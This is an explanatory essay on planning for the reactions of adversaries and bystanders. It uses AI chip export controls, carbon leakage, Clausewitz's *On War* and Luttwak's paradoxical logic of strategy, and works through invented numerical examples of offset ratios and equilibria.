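# How rivals and bystanders react to a strategy, and how to plan for it

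## What a plan must say about other people's reactions

A strategy is a set of actions chosen to reach a goal, with some idea of why they should work. Very often the goal depends on others the planner doesn't control, such as rival governments, competing companies, allies or suppliers. They notice what the planner does and adjust. How far, in which direction and how soon they adjust can decide whether the strategy works, changes nothing or leaves the planner worse off.

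Several fields study how others react to a strategy, under different names. Military writers have long dealt with the problem. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general, described war as a struggle against an opponent who reacts. Game theorists model these reactions, and climate economists measure one kind, called carbon leakage, which is the increase in emissions abroad that results when one country cuts its own. People who work on AI policy now face the same problem, because the value of a ban on chip sales, or of one company's decision to slow down, depends heavily on what everyone else does next.

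### Causal stories

Anyone who makes a strategy expects an action to produce the goal through a chain of steps. Military colleges call this chain a "theory of success" or "theory of victory". Steve Heffington, a colonel who teaches at the US National War College, gives a template in the Modern War Institute's *Channeling the Legacy of Kennan*: if we take action X, our target will respond with Y because of Z, and Y will bring the goal closer.

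Heffington's example is an American carrier group that sails through the Taiwan Strait after Chinese military aircraft have flown into Taiwan's air defence zone. The planner expects the Chinese government to conclude that the US is willing to defend Taiwan, which would make American threats more credible and a Chinese attack less likely. Heffington points out that the Chinese leadership might instead see an empty display, or even attack the ships. The plan also assumes a more general theory, that coercion works when the target believes in both the will and the capability behind the threat. He would therefore have the planner ask what China did the last time American ships made the trip, what else it could do this time, and what information would make one response seem more likely than another.

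The reaction is hard to overlook in the carrier example, because the ships achieve nothing without it. It is easier to miss in other plans. For example, a planner might reason that if we stop selling a rival a part it needs, the rival will have fewer parts and so build less. The planner is assuming that the rival will otherwise carry on as before, when it can buy the part from someone else, make it itself, or redesign its product to need less of it.

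Jeffrey Meiser, a political scientist at the University of Portland, argues in *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness* (2024) that most deficiencies in strategy come from misjudging what one's actions will cause, usually by overestimating it. He wants planners to write a "theory of failure" beside their theory of success, in which the action has less effect than they hoped or a different effect altogether. His example is the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. On his reading, the Biden administration expected a rapid exit to have no immediate effect on the country's stability, and the obvious theory of failure was that the Afghan forces would quickly collapse. Meiser was writing with hindsight, and his example illustrates the method without testing it, but it does show how a plan can leave out an ally's reaction.

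Part of the trouble may be how people learn to plan. American officers long learned strategy as a sum of ends, ways and means (the goal, the method and the resources). Milevski's *Western strategy's two logics* separates an instrumental logic, about using means to reach an end, from an adversarial logic, about dealing with someone who resists. The ends-ways-means model stresses the instrumental logic, so a planner can fill in all three parts without writing down what the opponent does. Brad Roberts, in War on the Rocks' *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory*, describes a US commission that found this kind of gap at the Defense Department, where it saw no clear thinking about how escalation might unfold.

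### Adversaries and bystanders

An adversary is an actor whose aims conflict with the plan and who may act to defeat it. An article in Military Strategy Magazine distinguishes the enemy from other obstacles in war, such as weather and disease, because only the enemy is actively trying to make matters harder.

A bystander is an actor who is not the plan's target but whose response changes its result, such as an ally, a supplier or a third country. Bystanders can affect a plan without ill will, and without knowing that it exists. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* describes how, if rich countries burn less oil, gas and coal, world prices may fall and buyers elsewhere may then burn more. A planner who asks how an adversary could defeat the plan should also ask what the plan makes cheaper, more expensive or more profitable for bystanders.

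The AI cases need three terms:

- AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel, and a few American companies, Nvidia above all, design most of the advanced ones.
- Training compute is the total amount of calculation that a developer spends on producing a model, and more of it has generally bought a more capable model.
- Export controls are rules that forbid companies to sell listed goods abroad, or to certain buyers, without a government licence; the US has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022.

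The chip controls were meant to slow down China's ability to develop AI, the consultant Paul Triolo told Pak (2026) in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*. The Chinese government and Chinese AI developers were therefore the adversaries, in the narrow sense used here. The owners of data centres in South-east Asia were bystanders who wanted rental income. Triolo explained that they could legally buy the chips and then rent them out to Chinese firms. Their business mattered enough that the US government issued rules against this remote access on 16 November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). A bystander can also change sides. The same report mentions a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of illegally diverting chips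 to China.

### Kinds of reaction

People who run into a new rule or a rival's move tend to do some mix of seven things.

- Comply: after the November 2026 rules, at least two companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia, according to an analyst in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.
- Substitute: Chinese developers turned to chips that the rules still allowed, models that need less computation and better software, by the account in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).
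- Evade: American prosecutors charged the owner of a Californian server business over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork, a case recounted in *5G CATS* (2026).
- Retaliate: US officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response to the November rules, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026); a Chinese ban on some material that American factories need would be one.
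- Speed up: owners of oil and coal who expect strict climate policy may extract more now, before the policy bites, which economists call the green paradox.
- Imitate: as the European Union phased in a charge on the carbon in certain imports, other governments, the American one included, began considering border measures of their own.
- Lobby: Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used to argue loudly in Washington for letting chip sales to China go on, according to The Straits Times.

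Whether a reaction hurts depends on the goal. A government that copies a carbon charge helps the climate, but one that copies an export ban may cut off supplies that the first country needs. Lobbying is unusual because it targets the plan itself rather than its logic, so the rule that survives may not be the one whose effects the planner worked out.

The explanation of how the chip controls would work is weakest on evasion and substitution. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls depend on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equal computing power in the cloud or pooling many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. In the smuggling cases that *5G CATS* covers, investigators pieced the route together from shipping and payment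 records months or years afterwards.

### Baseline, induced reaction and offset ratio

A list of possible reactions doesn't tell the planner how much they matter. For that one needs three quantities.

The baseline is what the other actor would have done without the action. People easily mistake it for the situation just before the action. *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's manual for appraising its own proposals, warns that business as usual "does not mean doing nothing", because people go on pursuing their aims whether or not the government steps in. It distinguishes outcomes that would have happened anyway ("deadweight") from those the intervention produces ("additionality").

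An induced reaction is the part of the other actor's behaviour that differs from the baseline because of the action. The offset ratio is the share of the action's direct effect that induced reactions cancel:

offset ratio = induced reactions that work against the action ÷ direct effect

net effect = direct effect × (1 − offset ratio)

The offset ratio is modeled on carbon leakage, which the UN's climate science panel (IPCC 2007) defined as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. The offset ratio also counts what the target itself does to make up the loss.

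Suppose a country bans the sale of AI chips to a rival. Without the ban, the rival would have had 115 units of computing power in a given year. That number is invented, and real ones are much less certain.

| Source of computing power | Without the ban | With the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported chips | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Home-made chips | 15 | 45 | +30 |
| Chips rented abroad | 0 | 25 | +25 |
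| Smuggled chips | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Total | 115 | 80 | −35 |

The direct effect of the ban is the loss of 100 imported units. A planner who assumes the rival won't react would expect it to be left with 15 units, a cut of 87%. But the rival makes 30 more units than it otherwise would have, rents 25 and smuggles 10. These induced reactions replace 65 of the 100 lost units, so the offset ratio is 65%. The ban has removed 35 units net, a cut of about 30%. That may well be worth having, but it is much smaller than the cut the planner expected.

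Only 30 of the rival's 45 home-made units after the ban are a reaction to it, because the rival would have made the other 15 anyway. Counting all 45 gives 45 + 25 + 10 = 80 and overstates the offset ratio as 80%, as if the ban had removed only 20 units.

The estimate that the rival's factories would have reached 15 units without the ban is uncertain. If they would have reached 30, we would still observe 80 units from the same sources, but the baseline would be 130, the induced reactions 50 and the offset ratio 50%, and the ban would have removed 50 units. The ban's estimated effect therefore depends on a number that nobody will ever observe. The chip case has the same problem. The controls hastened the move to Chinese chips, but Pak also quotes Steven Hai, a scholar in China, who says that the current five-year plan focuses on home-grown innovation across key sectors. Some of the growth would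 have come regardless, and people will disagree about how much.

An offset ratio can reach or exceed 100%. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) describes a Dutch case in which saving a tonne of carbon dioxide at home increases electricity imports and adds a tonne of emissions in other European countries, so total emissions don't fall. Above 100%, the action backfires. The ratio can also be negative, which means other people's reactions add to the action's effect. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* allows for this possibility in the case of leakage.

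Some scholars doubt that a planner can work any of this out beforehand. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *System Effects* (1997) that unintended consequences are unavoidable and unpredictable, and that the total effect of what people do isn't the sum of their separate actions. *System effects and the problem of prediction* attributes the difficulty to people responding to their own reading of the situation, which may be mistaken in ways that outsiders can't foresee. A review of Jervis's book, also titled *System Effects*, objects that economists already know a change can have one direct effect and the opposite effect once everyone has adjusted, and that many of Jervis's surprises seem to come from not considering all the causes at work. Both views are partly right, because the kinds of reaction are few enough to list in advance but their sizes are guesswork. It therefore makes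 sense to test the plan against a range of offset ratios and find the value at which it stops being worthwhile.

Forecasts can also overstate reactions. Resources for the Future notes that models made before a policy have tended to predict more carbon leakage than later studies found. This seems at odds with Meiser's view that strategists overestimate what their actions achieve, perhaps because leakage modellers set out to look for reactions and the strategists he has in mind often don't.

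### Timing

A reaction that takes five years may not spoil a plan that needs two. In the invented example, suppose the rival can rent and smuggle chips within months but needs five years to build the extra factories. For the first two years it has 15 + 25 + 10 = 50 units instead of 115, so the ban removes 65 units and the offset ratio is 35%. The ratio climbs to 65% only after the factories are built. If the ban's purpose is to hold a lead until some agreement takes effect in two years, the 35% figure is the relevant one. If the purpose is a permanent lead, even 65% may be too low, because the factories' output won't stop at 45 units.

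People who disagree about the real chip controls are often disagreeing about this. Analysts who spoke to The Straits Times expected the November 2026 rules to set Chinese AI back in the near term and, at the same time, to turn home-grown chips from a back-up plan into a priority. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) grants that controls make computing power harder and dearer to get in the short term, but finds little current or historical evidence that the resulting gap lasts long. (It also cites a forecast that the output of Huawei, the leading Chinese chip maker, will shrink relative to Nvidia's up to 2027, so "long" is doing some work there.)

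Reactions can also come before a rule takes effect. In the green paradox, the announcement of a future rule is enough to make an oil producer pump more. Chinese companies were rushing to get computing capacity overseas before the US announced its November rules, which fits the same pattern, though they had many other reasons to want it. A plan's account of cause and effect should therefore include the months between its announcement and its enforcement.

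### Evidence about reactions

*Reason for Victory* (2025) advises officers assessing a policy option to state the theory behind it, including its causal element, and then ask what evidence supports it or counts against it. Evidence about reactions is hard to get. In *Symposium on Jervis's System Effects*, Monteiro observed that many politically important system effects don't suit experiments or large statistical studies, but that scholars must study them anyway. Planners are left to combine several imperfect kinds of evidence.

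Theory, from Clausewitz through arms race models to game theory, can show which reactions are possible and under what conditions more effort by one side should draw more or less from the other, but not how large the reaction will be. Experiments and surveys can show whether people think about a rival's reply at all, and they have a proper baseline because researchers can compare groups that differ in only one respect. However, their participants risk little, and few have ever made such a decision in office. In wargames, someone plays the adversary, which can reveal reactions that no planner had listed, but a handful of games is weak evidence of how likely each reaction is.

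Past cases of restraint and technology denial show what governments did when the stakes were real, but the baseline in those cases is a matter of historical judgement. The current AI cases (chip controls, pauses by developers, developers' responses to regulation) are closest to the decisions people now face, but the slowest reactions haven't had time to happen. Smugglers, lobbyists and governments all have reasons to hide or exaggerate the reactions that have happened.

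## Clausewitz on war against an opponent who reacts

Carl von Clausewitz fought against revolutionary France and Napoleon, mostly as a Prussian officer, and spent his later years writing a long theoretical book about war. He died in 1831 before he finished revising it, and his widow Marie published it as *Vom Kriege* (*On War*). Its readers still disagree about how much a planner can foresee when the opponent reacts.

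### The duel and the three reciprocal actions

Clausewitz begins *On War* by describing war as a duel on a larger scale, in which each side uses force to make the other do its will. His word for duel, *Zweikampf*, literally means "two-struggle", and he pictures a pair of wrestlers. The historian Alan Beyerchen points out in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992) that wrestlers get into positions that neither could hold without the other's weight. Someone who studied only one of them could not explain his posture.

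Clausewitz then asks what would happen if nothing held the wrestlers back. He finds three "reciprocal actions" (*Wechselwirkungen*, which newer translations call interactions), and each pushes both sides towards an extreme.

- Force: a side that uses force without restraint gains an advantage over one that holds back, so the other side has to match it, and logic sets no point at which the matching stops.
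- Aim: as long as I haven't disarmed my opponent, he may disarm me. Each side therefore has to try to make the other defenceless, even if it would have settled for less.
- Effort: an opponent's power to resist is the product of his means and the strength of his will. I estimate it and try to exceed it, he does the same to me, and both efforts rise.

In this argument, each side reaches the extreme by reasoning correctly about what the other could do, even if neither is angry. Mathematical arms race models of the twentieth century described a similar escalation in equations. Each side's estimates of the other are also uncertain, because a commander can roughly count the enemy's soldiers and guns but has to guess how strong the enemy's will is.

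### Why real wars stop short

Clausewitz didn't expect actual wars to reach these extremes. He thought a war would reach them only if it broke out suddenly with no history behind it, if a single blow or several simultaneous ones decided it, and if its result were final.

Real opponents have a history, so each knows something of the other's government, army and habits. Each can judge the other by what he is and does, which is usually well short of the worst he could do in theory. A state also cannot use all its strength at once, because its territory, population and allies come into play over time. If a single blow decided the war, each side would prepare to the utmost, because it could never make up for an omission. When more blows will follow, each side tends to hold something back. A beaten state often treats defeat as a temporary evil that later politics may repair.

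In his discussion of later blows, Clausewitz says that whatever one side leaves undone out of weakness gives the other a real reason to limit its own effort. Reciprocal action can therefore lower the effort on both sides as well as raise it. A planner who has learned only the three extremes will expect every move to provoke a bigger one, but *On War* doesn't support that expectation.

Politics also sets the level of effort. The less a state demands of its opponent, the less hard the opponent will try to refuse, and the less effort the state itself needs to make. But Clausewitz immediately adds that the same demand can bring different reactions from different peoples, or from the same people at different times. When relations between two states are tense, a trivial quarrel can set off what he calls "a real explosion".

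Scholars dispute how seriously Clausewitz meant the extremes, which affects how a planner should use them. Late in *On War*, he writes that Napoleon had nearly achieved "absolute war". Military Strategy Magazine's *The Continuing Relevance of Clausewitz* translates the term as "pure war", an idea free of all real constraints, and treats the remarks about Napoleon as lapses. Bassford (2023), in *Clausewitz's Categories of War and the Supersession of 'Absolute War'*, attributes much of the confusion to the posthumous text, which kept discussion that Clausewitz's later thinking had superseded.

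For planning, it matters where escalation comes from. The Clausewitz scholar Andreas Herberg-Rothe describes two readings of Clausewitz. In one, wars escalate because of the politics and societies around them; in the other, action and counter-action tend to escalate by themselves and may escape political control. He finds passages that support each reading and thinks nobody can settle the matter dogmatically. The three reciprocal actions are best read as describing a pressure to escalate, whose strength in a given case depends on the conditions Clausewitz lists.

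### Why both sides may wait

Armies in most wars spend much of their time doing nothing. This seems odd if one side's gain is the other's loss, because whenever waiting helps one side it hurts the other, which should then attack. Clausewitz's main explanation is that defence is stronger than attack. The defender only has to keep what he has, which is easier than taking something, and he benefits from the ground and from any time the attacker lets pass. The attacker also tends to lose strength as he advances, towards what Clausewitz calls the culminating point.

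An example with invented numbers shows how this stops both sides. Suppose that A has a strength of 10 this year and next, that B has 8 this year and 12 next year, and that defending multiplies a side's strength by 1.5.

| Who attacks, and when | Attacker's strength | Defender's strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, this year | 10 | 8 × 1.5 = 12 | attack fails |
| B, this year | 8 | 10 × 1.5 = 15 | attack fails |
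| A, next year | 10 | 12 × 1.5 = 18 | attack fails |
| B, next year | 12 | 10 × 1.5 = 15 | attack fails |

B is gaining strength, so A would like to fight this year. But A isn't strong enough to give up the advantage of defending, and does better to wait, even if that means defending against a stronger B next year, so neither side attacks. If defending multiplied strength by only 1.1, A would win by attacking now (10 against 8.8) but lose to an attack by B next year (11 against 12), and would have every reason to attack at once. With the same forces, whether A attacks depends on how much defending helps.

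Clausewitz adds that a commander knows his own situation but has only uncertain reports of his opponent's. This can lead him to attack when he should wait, but Clausewitz thinks people more often overrate than underrate the enemy. Ignorance on both sides therefore tends to slow a war down.

### An object that reacts

Book Two of *On War* is about what a theory of war can be. *The Clausewitzian Ideal and Its Implications* notes how much Clausewitz relied on Book Two to make himself understood, and rejects some scholars' practice of treating the first chapter of Book One as the only part that states his considered views.

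Clausewitz criticizes writers who had tried to turn the conduct of war into a system. Some based everything on numerical superiority, others on the supply of food, and one reduced strategy to the angle between an army and its supply base. He grants that each was partly right. But they looked for fixed quantities where everything varies, dealt only with material things, and considered only "activity on one side" although each side is always acting on the other.

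In the next chapter Clausewitz compares war with other kinds of work. A craftsman applies his will to inanimate matter. A painter or poet works on human minds and feelings, which are alive but, as he sees it, passive and yielding. In war, "the will is directed at an animate object that reacts" (the standard translation by Michael Howard and Peter Paret, 1976). He therefore classes war as part of social life, closest to business competition and state policy, rather than as an art or a science. So he had no objection to applying the argument beyond armies.

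Clausewitz argues that no rulebook can work against an opponent who reacts. A rule has to cover a class of cases, such as all river crossings or all sieges. But he holds that the effect of a measure on the enemy is the most individual thing about any action, because it depends on who this enemy is and how he sees his position. A general rule therefore can't account for the enemy's reaction, which decides the result. Beyerchen adds that opponents in war, unlike chess players, often try to change whatever rules there are. Clausewitz concludes that no theory can serve a commander as scaffolding that supports him on every side, because he will be without it whenever he has to rely on his own talent.

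Clausewitz still thought theory was useful. It can separate ideas that people have confused, explain what the available means are good for and show their probable effects. He thought a commander should learn from it before going to war, as a pupil learns from a tutor who won't guide him for the rest of his life.

### Beyerchen's reading

Beyerchen thinks that this argument makes better sense in the vocabulary of modern mathematics, and that Clausewitz saw war as nonlinear. A linear system meets two conditions. Its output is proportional to its input, so that doubling the cause doubles the effect, and effects add up, so that one can study the parts separately and sum the answers. In symbols, for any inputs *x* and *y* and any number *a*:

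f(ax) = a·f(x)

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

A system that breaks either condition is nonlinear.

In the invented chip ban from the previous section, the rival lost 100 imported units but only 35 net. A ban on a tenth as many chips would achieve nothing if the rival could replace all 10 lost units by renting, since it can rent up to 25 abroad. The offset ratio would then be 100%, compared with 65% for the large ban. A planner who assumed that the effect shrinks in proportion to the ban might wrongly expect a net loss of 3.5 units.

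Much of Beyerchen's evidence concerns effects out of proportion to their causes. Clausewitz says that a lost battle hurts the loser more than it helps the winner, and that the damage then grows as soldiers desert or drop their weapons, which lowers morale and leads more of them to desert. He calls the gap between war on paper and real war "friction", and traces it to countless small mishaps, any of which may begin with the least important man in the army. The explosion set off by a trivial quarrel is another example.

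Clausewitz also complains that critics make their task easy by taking an action out of its setting and looking only at its immediate effects, when every part of a war influences the rest. The means a government has chosen may even change its goal. Beyerchen compares this with the mathematician Henri Poincaré's observation that people cut the world into slices to study it, and that when two slices affect each other, the result looks like chance.

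In Beyerchen's favourite passage, at the end of the first chapter, Clausewitz says that theory must hover between three tendencies of war (violent passion, chance and political reason) like an object suspended between three magnets. A pendulum swinging over three equal magnets follows a long, tangled path that no second attempt will repeat, because nobody can release it from exactly the same position. Physicists call such behaviour chaotic, meaning that starting differences too small to measure lead to quite different paths. Beyerchen claims only that Clausewitz saw a similar mixture of order and unpredictability in war, not that he anticipated chaos theory. *War Is the Storm* (2022), an article in the Naval War College Review, goes further and puts complexity at the core of Clausewitz's theory.

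### What a planner can still forecast

A nonlinear system can still be predictable. The chip example breaks the rule of proportion, but anyone who knew how much computing power the rival could rent would predict the result correctly. Precise prediction fails when a system is also very sensitive to its starting point. Beyerchen makes this point when he defines chaos, and he notes that the same system can behave in both orderly and chaotic ways. The passages he quotes show that Clausewitz believed small causes could have large effects in war, but they don't show how often this happens.

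Friction can be read as evidence that war is unpredictable or that it is partly predictable. One mishap may grow until it loses a battle. But the effects of thousands of mishaps may also average out, and Clausewitz says that they combine to lower performance, so that one always falls short of the goal. This gives planners a useful forecast that the plan will go worse and more slowly than it does on paper.

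Beyerchen grants that one can anticipate "the overall kind of pattern" in the pendulum's motion, though not its path. Similarly, a planner can list a rival's likely reactions without knowing how large they will be.

A more pessimistic reading of Clausewitz rests partly on the word "unpredictable". In the Howard and Paret translation, which Beyerchen quotes, the very nature of interaction "is bound to make it unpredictable". In J. J. Graham's 1873 translation, which is closer to the German, reciprocal action opposes "anything like a regular plan". Graham's wording rules out a fixed schedule that ignores what the enemy does, but it leaves room for a plan that includes a guess at the enemy's replies and alternatives if the guess is wrong.

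Clausewitz guessed how opponents would react and expected commanders to do the same. In Book One he says that each side will use the laws of probability to judge what the other is likely to do, given the other's character, institutions and situation. In Book Two he criticises Napoleon for turning away from the Prussian commander Blücher in February 1814, after beating him several times, to attack the larger army under the Austrian Schwarzenberg. Clausewitz argues that Napoleon should have kept after Blücher, whose boldness drew the other allies along, and that Schwarzenberg would then have retreated towards the Rhine instead of marching on Paris. Nobody can check this, as with any baseline, but it is a definite claim about how an opponent would have reacted, based on what Clausewitz knew of the men involved.

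Herberg-Rothe likewise argues that Clausewitz rejected closed systems but not every rule or tendency. He offers the sine curve as a picture of something that is always changing and still follows a law. (The comparison is generous to war, since a sine curve repeats itself and wars don't.)

Clausewitz also says that forecasting is easiest when results are material and gets harder as they turn into motives that act on someone's will. He thinks it is easier, for example, to give rules for fighting a battle than for using the victory. By the same reasoning, a government that bans chip sales can estimate the drop in shipments far better than it can estimate how the other government will respond.

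## Luttwak's paradoxical logic of strategy

Clausewitz held that no rulebook can guide a commander against an opponent who reacts. Edward Luttwak, a strategist and longtime adviser to the American military, went further in a 1987 book, revised in 2001. He argued that the sensible choice in war can be the worse one, because the enemy can also see that it is sensible and will prepare for it.

In *Strategy*, Luttwak distinguishes two kinds of logic. Linear logic is his term for common sense, such as eating less to lose weight. (He uses "linear" more loosely than Beyerchen does.) In paradoxical logic, opposites come together or change places, as in the Roman proverb that those who want peace should prepare for war. Luttwak claims that this logic applies throughout strategy, which for him covers all human relations under actual or possible armed conflict. One of his examples is nuclear deterrence,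 in which a government spends heavily on weapons it must never use, and its rivals see a defence against such weapons as provocative.

### The good road and the bad road

An army might have two roads to its objective, one broad, direct and paved, the other narrow, winding and unpaved. Anyone would take the good road in peacetime, but in war the enemy also knows which road is better and will probably put troops there, so the bad road may be undefended because it is bad.

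The advantage comes from surprise. Luttwak thinks surprise briefly suspends the whole difficulty of strategy, because a surprised enemy isn't reacting. While that lasts, fighting a war is "mere administration". Other military writers tend to list surprise alongside advantages such as better weapons or a stronger position.

But taking the bad road tires the men, wears out vehicles, uses up supplies and leaves more stragglers behind. Other ways of achieving surprise have drawbacks too. In 1980 the US sent a force to rescue American diplomats held in Iran, under such strict secrecy that the army, air force and marine units never rehearsed together. They first met in the Iranian desert, where they misunderstood or ignored orders, and the raid failed. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies built large numbers of dummies to make German pilots think that an army would cross the Channel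 further north, but German reconnaissance planes could no longer get through to see them. Captured spies whom the Allies had turned misled the Germans about the crossing using almost no resources.

Indirect plans are also more complicated, so they offer more chances for what Clausewitz called friction. A general who takes the bad road therefore accepts a greater risk that his own army will fail to carry out the plan, in return for a smaller risk from the enemy. He is certain to lose some strength but may not achieve surprise. The choice is worthwhile if surprise weakens the enemy's reaction by more than the detour weakens the attacker. A general who used almost his whole army as a decoy would achieve surprise but have too few troops left to win. Luttwak says that commanders routinely ignore the advice to do whatever the enemy least expects, "and with good reason".

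Some invented numbers show what the choice looks like from both sides. The table gives the attacker's chance of getting through.

| | Defender guards the good road | Defender guards the bad road |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes the good road | 20% | 80% |
| Attacker takes the bad road | 60% | 20% |

The bad road's condition lowers the attacker's chance of success from 80% to 60%. The attacker should accept that loss if the defender is on the good road. But a defender who knows Luttwak's argument will guard the bad road, and then the attacker should take the good one, and so on without end.

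Steven Postrel, who taught business strategy, pointed out in Reason's *The Paradoxes of War* that game theorists know where this reasoning settles. In what they call an equilibrium, each general chooses a road at random, with probabilities he wouldn't want to change even if he learned the other's. Here the attacker takes the bad road 60% of the time, the defender guards the good road 60% of the time, and the attacker gets through 44% of the time whichever road he takes.

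The equilibrium explains part of Luttwak's example, but a paradox remains. Suppose rain damages the bad road, so that an attacker who finds it unguarded gets through only 40% of the time instead of 60%. Because that road is now less of a threat, the defender guards the good one more, 75% of the time. In the new equilibrium the attacker takes the bad road 75% of the time, more often than before the rain, even though his overall chance of getting through falls to 35%. Luttwak's reversal therefore holds as a claim about how often to do the unexpected thing, but not as a rule that one should always do it.

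### How a measure loses its value

Luttwak also applies the logic to how strategies develop over time. Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy* quotes him as saying that a course of action "will tend to evolve into its opposite" unless some outside change intervenes. For example, when one side does a lot of damage with a new weapon, the other looks for a countermeasure, and looks harder the more damage it has suffered. The weapon then becomes less useful, and its owner starts work on a reply to the countermeasure.

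British night bombers achieved little against Germany in the first two years of the Second World War. Germany, which had built its air force mainly for attack, had weak defences at night. As the threat grew, the Germans rapidly expanded their night fighter force and radar, and by March 1944 they had won a tactical victory over the British bombers.

An enemy who concentrates on the most alarming weapon may neglect a lesser one. According to Hungarian Conservative's close account of the book, the lesser weapon can then keep doing serious damage because nobody has developed a countermeasure to it.

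A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose that each year the enemy cancels a share of a weapon's remaining effect, and that this share is proportional to the weapon's initial damage. If a weapon that starts at 100 units of damage loses half its effect each year, one that starts at 20 loses a tenth.

| Year | Conspicuous weapon | Modest weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 18 |
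| 3 | 25 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 13.1 |

In the fourth year the modest weapon does more damage than the conspicuous one, but over all five years the conspicuous one does more than twice as much (194 units against 82). If both stayed in use forever, each would do 200 units, because the conspicuous weapon is five times as strong but fades five times as fast. The conspicuous weapon does its damage sooner, which helps if the war is short. Fading is therefore a poor reason to avoid strong measures, though it makes their first-year results an unreliable guide for planning.

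Luttwak therefore urges weapons designers, in a passage that Warbird Forum quotes, to develop varied, second-best equipment alongside the best design, although engineers will see little merit in it. That way, an enemy who defeats one type hasn't defeated them all. Hood (2020), in *The Logic of War and Peace*, adds that a military that standardises its equipment to save money gives all of it the same weaknesses, and that a highly specialised weapon can't adapt to a broad countermeasure.

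### The culminating point

Clausewitz argued that an attacker loses strength as he advances because he has to leave troops behind to hold what he has taken, and his supplies have farther to travel. The defender, meanwhile, falls back towards his own bases and may find allies. The culminating point is the point past which further success weakens the winning side. An attacker who goes beyond it may be too weak to withstand a counterattack.

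Hungarian Conservative recounts Luttwak's example of the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. The Germans advanced quickly and encircled large Soviet forces, but they had to govern the territory behind them and supply an army ever further from home. Meanwhile, the Red Army gathered its scattered forces nearer to its supply centres and learned from its defeats. By the time the Germans reached the outskirts of Moscow, their victories had exhausted them.

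Luttwak extends the idea from armies to success of every kind, including political success. In a talk about the book, *Strategy* (2002), he contrasted a conqueror with McDonald's. A company with 2,730 restaurants doesn't weaken itself by opening another, but a state that keeps winning frightens neutral bystanders into becoming its adversaries, and the enemies it has beaten find new supporters.

Luttwak also imagined a perfect antitank weapon that no countermeasure could defeat. Armies would stop using tanks, so the success of a weapon that destroys only tanks would leave it with no targets. It would presumably still satisfy anyone whose aim was to get rid of enemy tanks.

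A fleet can overdo its own protection, as Luttwak argues in "Protecting the Fleet: Overdoing Success", a section of the chapter on the culminating point in the revised edition of *Strategy* (2001). The enemy acquires a new way of sinking ships, such as a torpedo or a missile, and the navy adds defences that defeat it. The ships survive, so each addition looks like a success. But each one also uses money, people and deck space that could have gone to attack. After enough rounds the fleet does little except protect itself, and the enemy has removed most of its offensive power without sinking a ship.

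American aircraft carriers show how expensive protection can be. Cato Institute (1990) reports Luttwak's estimate that keeping 90 planes at sea takes more than $6 billion worth of ships and the pay and pensions of 8,000 people. That is about $67 million of ships and 89 people for each plane, and some of the planes are there to guard the ships. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Carrier Myth*, the navy built many of its newest cruisers and destroyers to protect carriers against waves of Soviet bombers and cruise missiles. (The magazine promotes air power, so it is not a neutral source on carriers.) These figures can't show that the navy had passed the culminating point, because that would require knowing how much attacking power a cheaper and more vulnerable fleet would have kept in a war.

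### Five levels, and where common sense still works

Luttwak divides strategy into five levels: technical (weapon against weapon), tactical (units fighting on particular ground), operational (how larger forces fight a battle), theatre (a whole region of a war) and grand strategy, where military force interacts with diplomacy and economics. Hood explains that action and reaction take place at every level, and that the levels won't necessarily work in harmony.

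His main example is a Cold War proposal. NATO, the Western alliance, had far fewer tanks than the Soviets, and some analysts wanted to stop the Soviet tanks with large numbers of infantry carrying cheap guided missiles. Reason follows his argument up through the levels of strategy, and the missile's apparent advantage shrinks at each step. At the technical level, the missile looks superb, since a cheap weapon destroys an expensive one. At the tactical level, terrain, weather, artillery fire and low morale make it less effective. At the operational level, the Soviet commander can mass his tanks on a narrow front and overwhelm the few missile teams there. At the theatre level, most of the other teams are far from the fighting and can't reach it in time to help.

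The levels can also reinforce one another. In July 1943 the Germans attacked a bulge in the Soviet front around Kursk. In Luttwak's account, Soviet mines and antitank guns wore down the German tanks, and massed tank units stood behind these defenses, ready to counterattack. The Soviet forces there were strong enough because Stalin had trusted his intelligence service and weakened the rest of a thousand-mile front. Yet excellence at the lower levels can't make up for a bad grand strategy. Luttwak remarked in his talk that Hitler's army won almost every battle, but no amount of skill could offset having Italy and Bulgaria as allies against Russia and America.

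Luttwak thinks that ordinary economic logic holds in commerce, culture, family life and government by consent, where law or custom limits rivalry. Two hamburger chains may treat each other badly, but they can't burn down each other's restaurants. In Hood's summary, a linear, economic logic also applies in war to the quantity and quality of weapons, so if neither side acts strategically, the side with more resources will usually win.

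Luttwak's line between war and commerce is doubtful. Postrel observes in Reason that companies also face paradoxes in pricing and in keeping competitors out, and that high costs can sometimes be more profitable than low ones. Luttwak can fairly reply that reversals in business are milder because law limits what a competitor may do, but that makes the difference one of degree. The good road becomes bad because an enemy is watching and can respond, and companies also have rivals who watch and respond. Clausewitz, who thought war was close to business competition, seems nearer the truth.

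### What the theory predicts

A planner can turn Luttwak's argument into predictions about the offset ratio.

- The ratio should rise with time, as the opponent finds answers.
- It should rise faster for a measure that does more harm, because the opponent tries harder.
- It should rise faster for a narrow measure than for a broad one, because one countermeasure is enough to defeat it.

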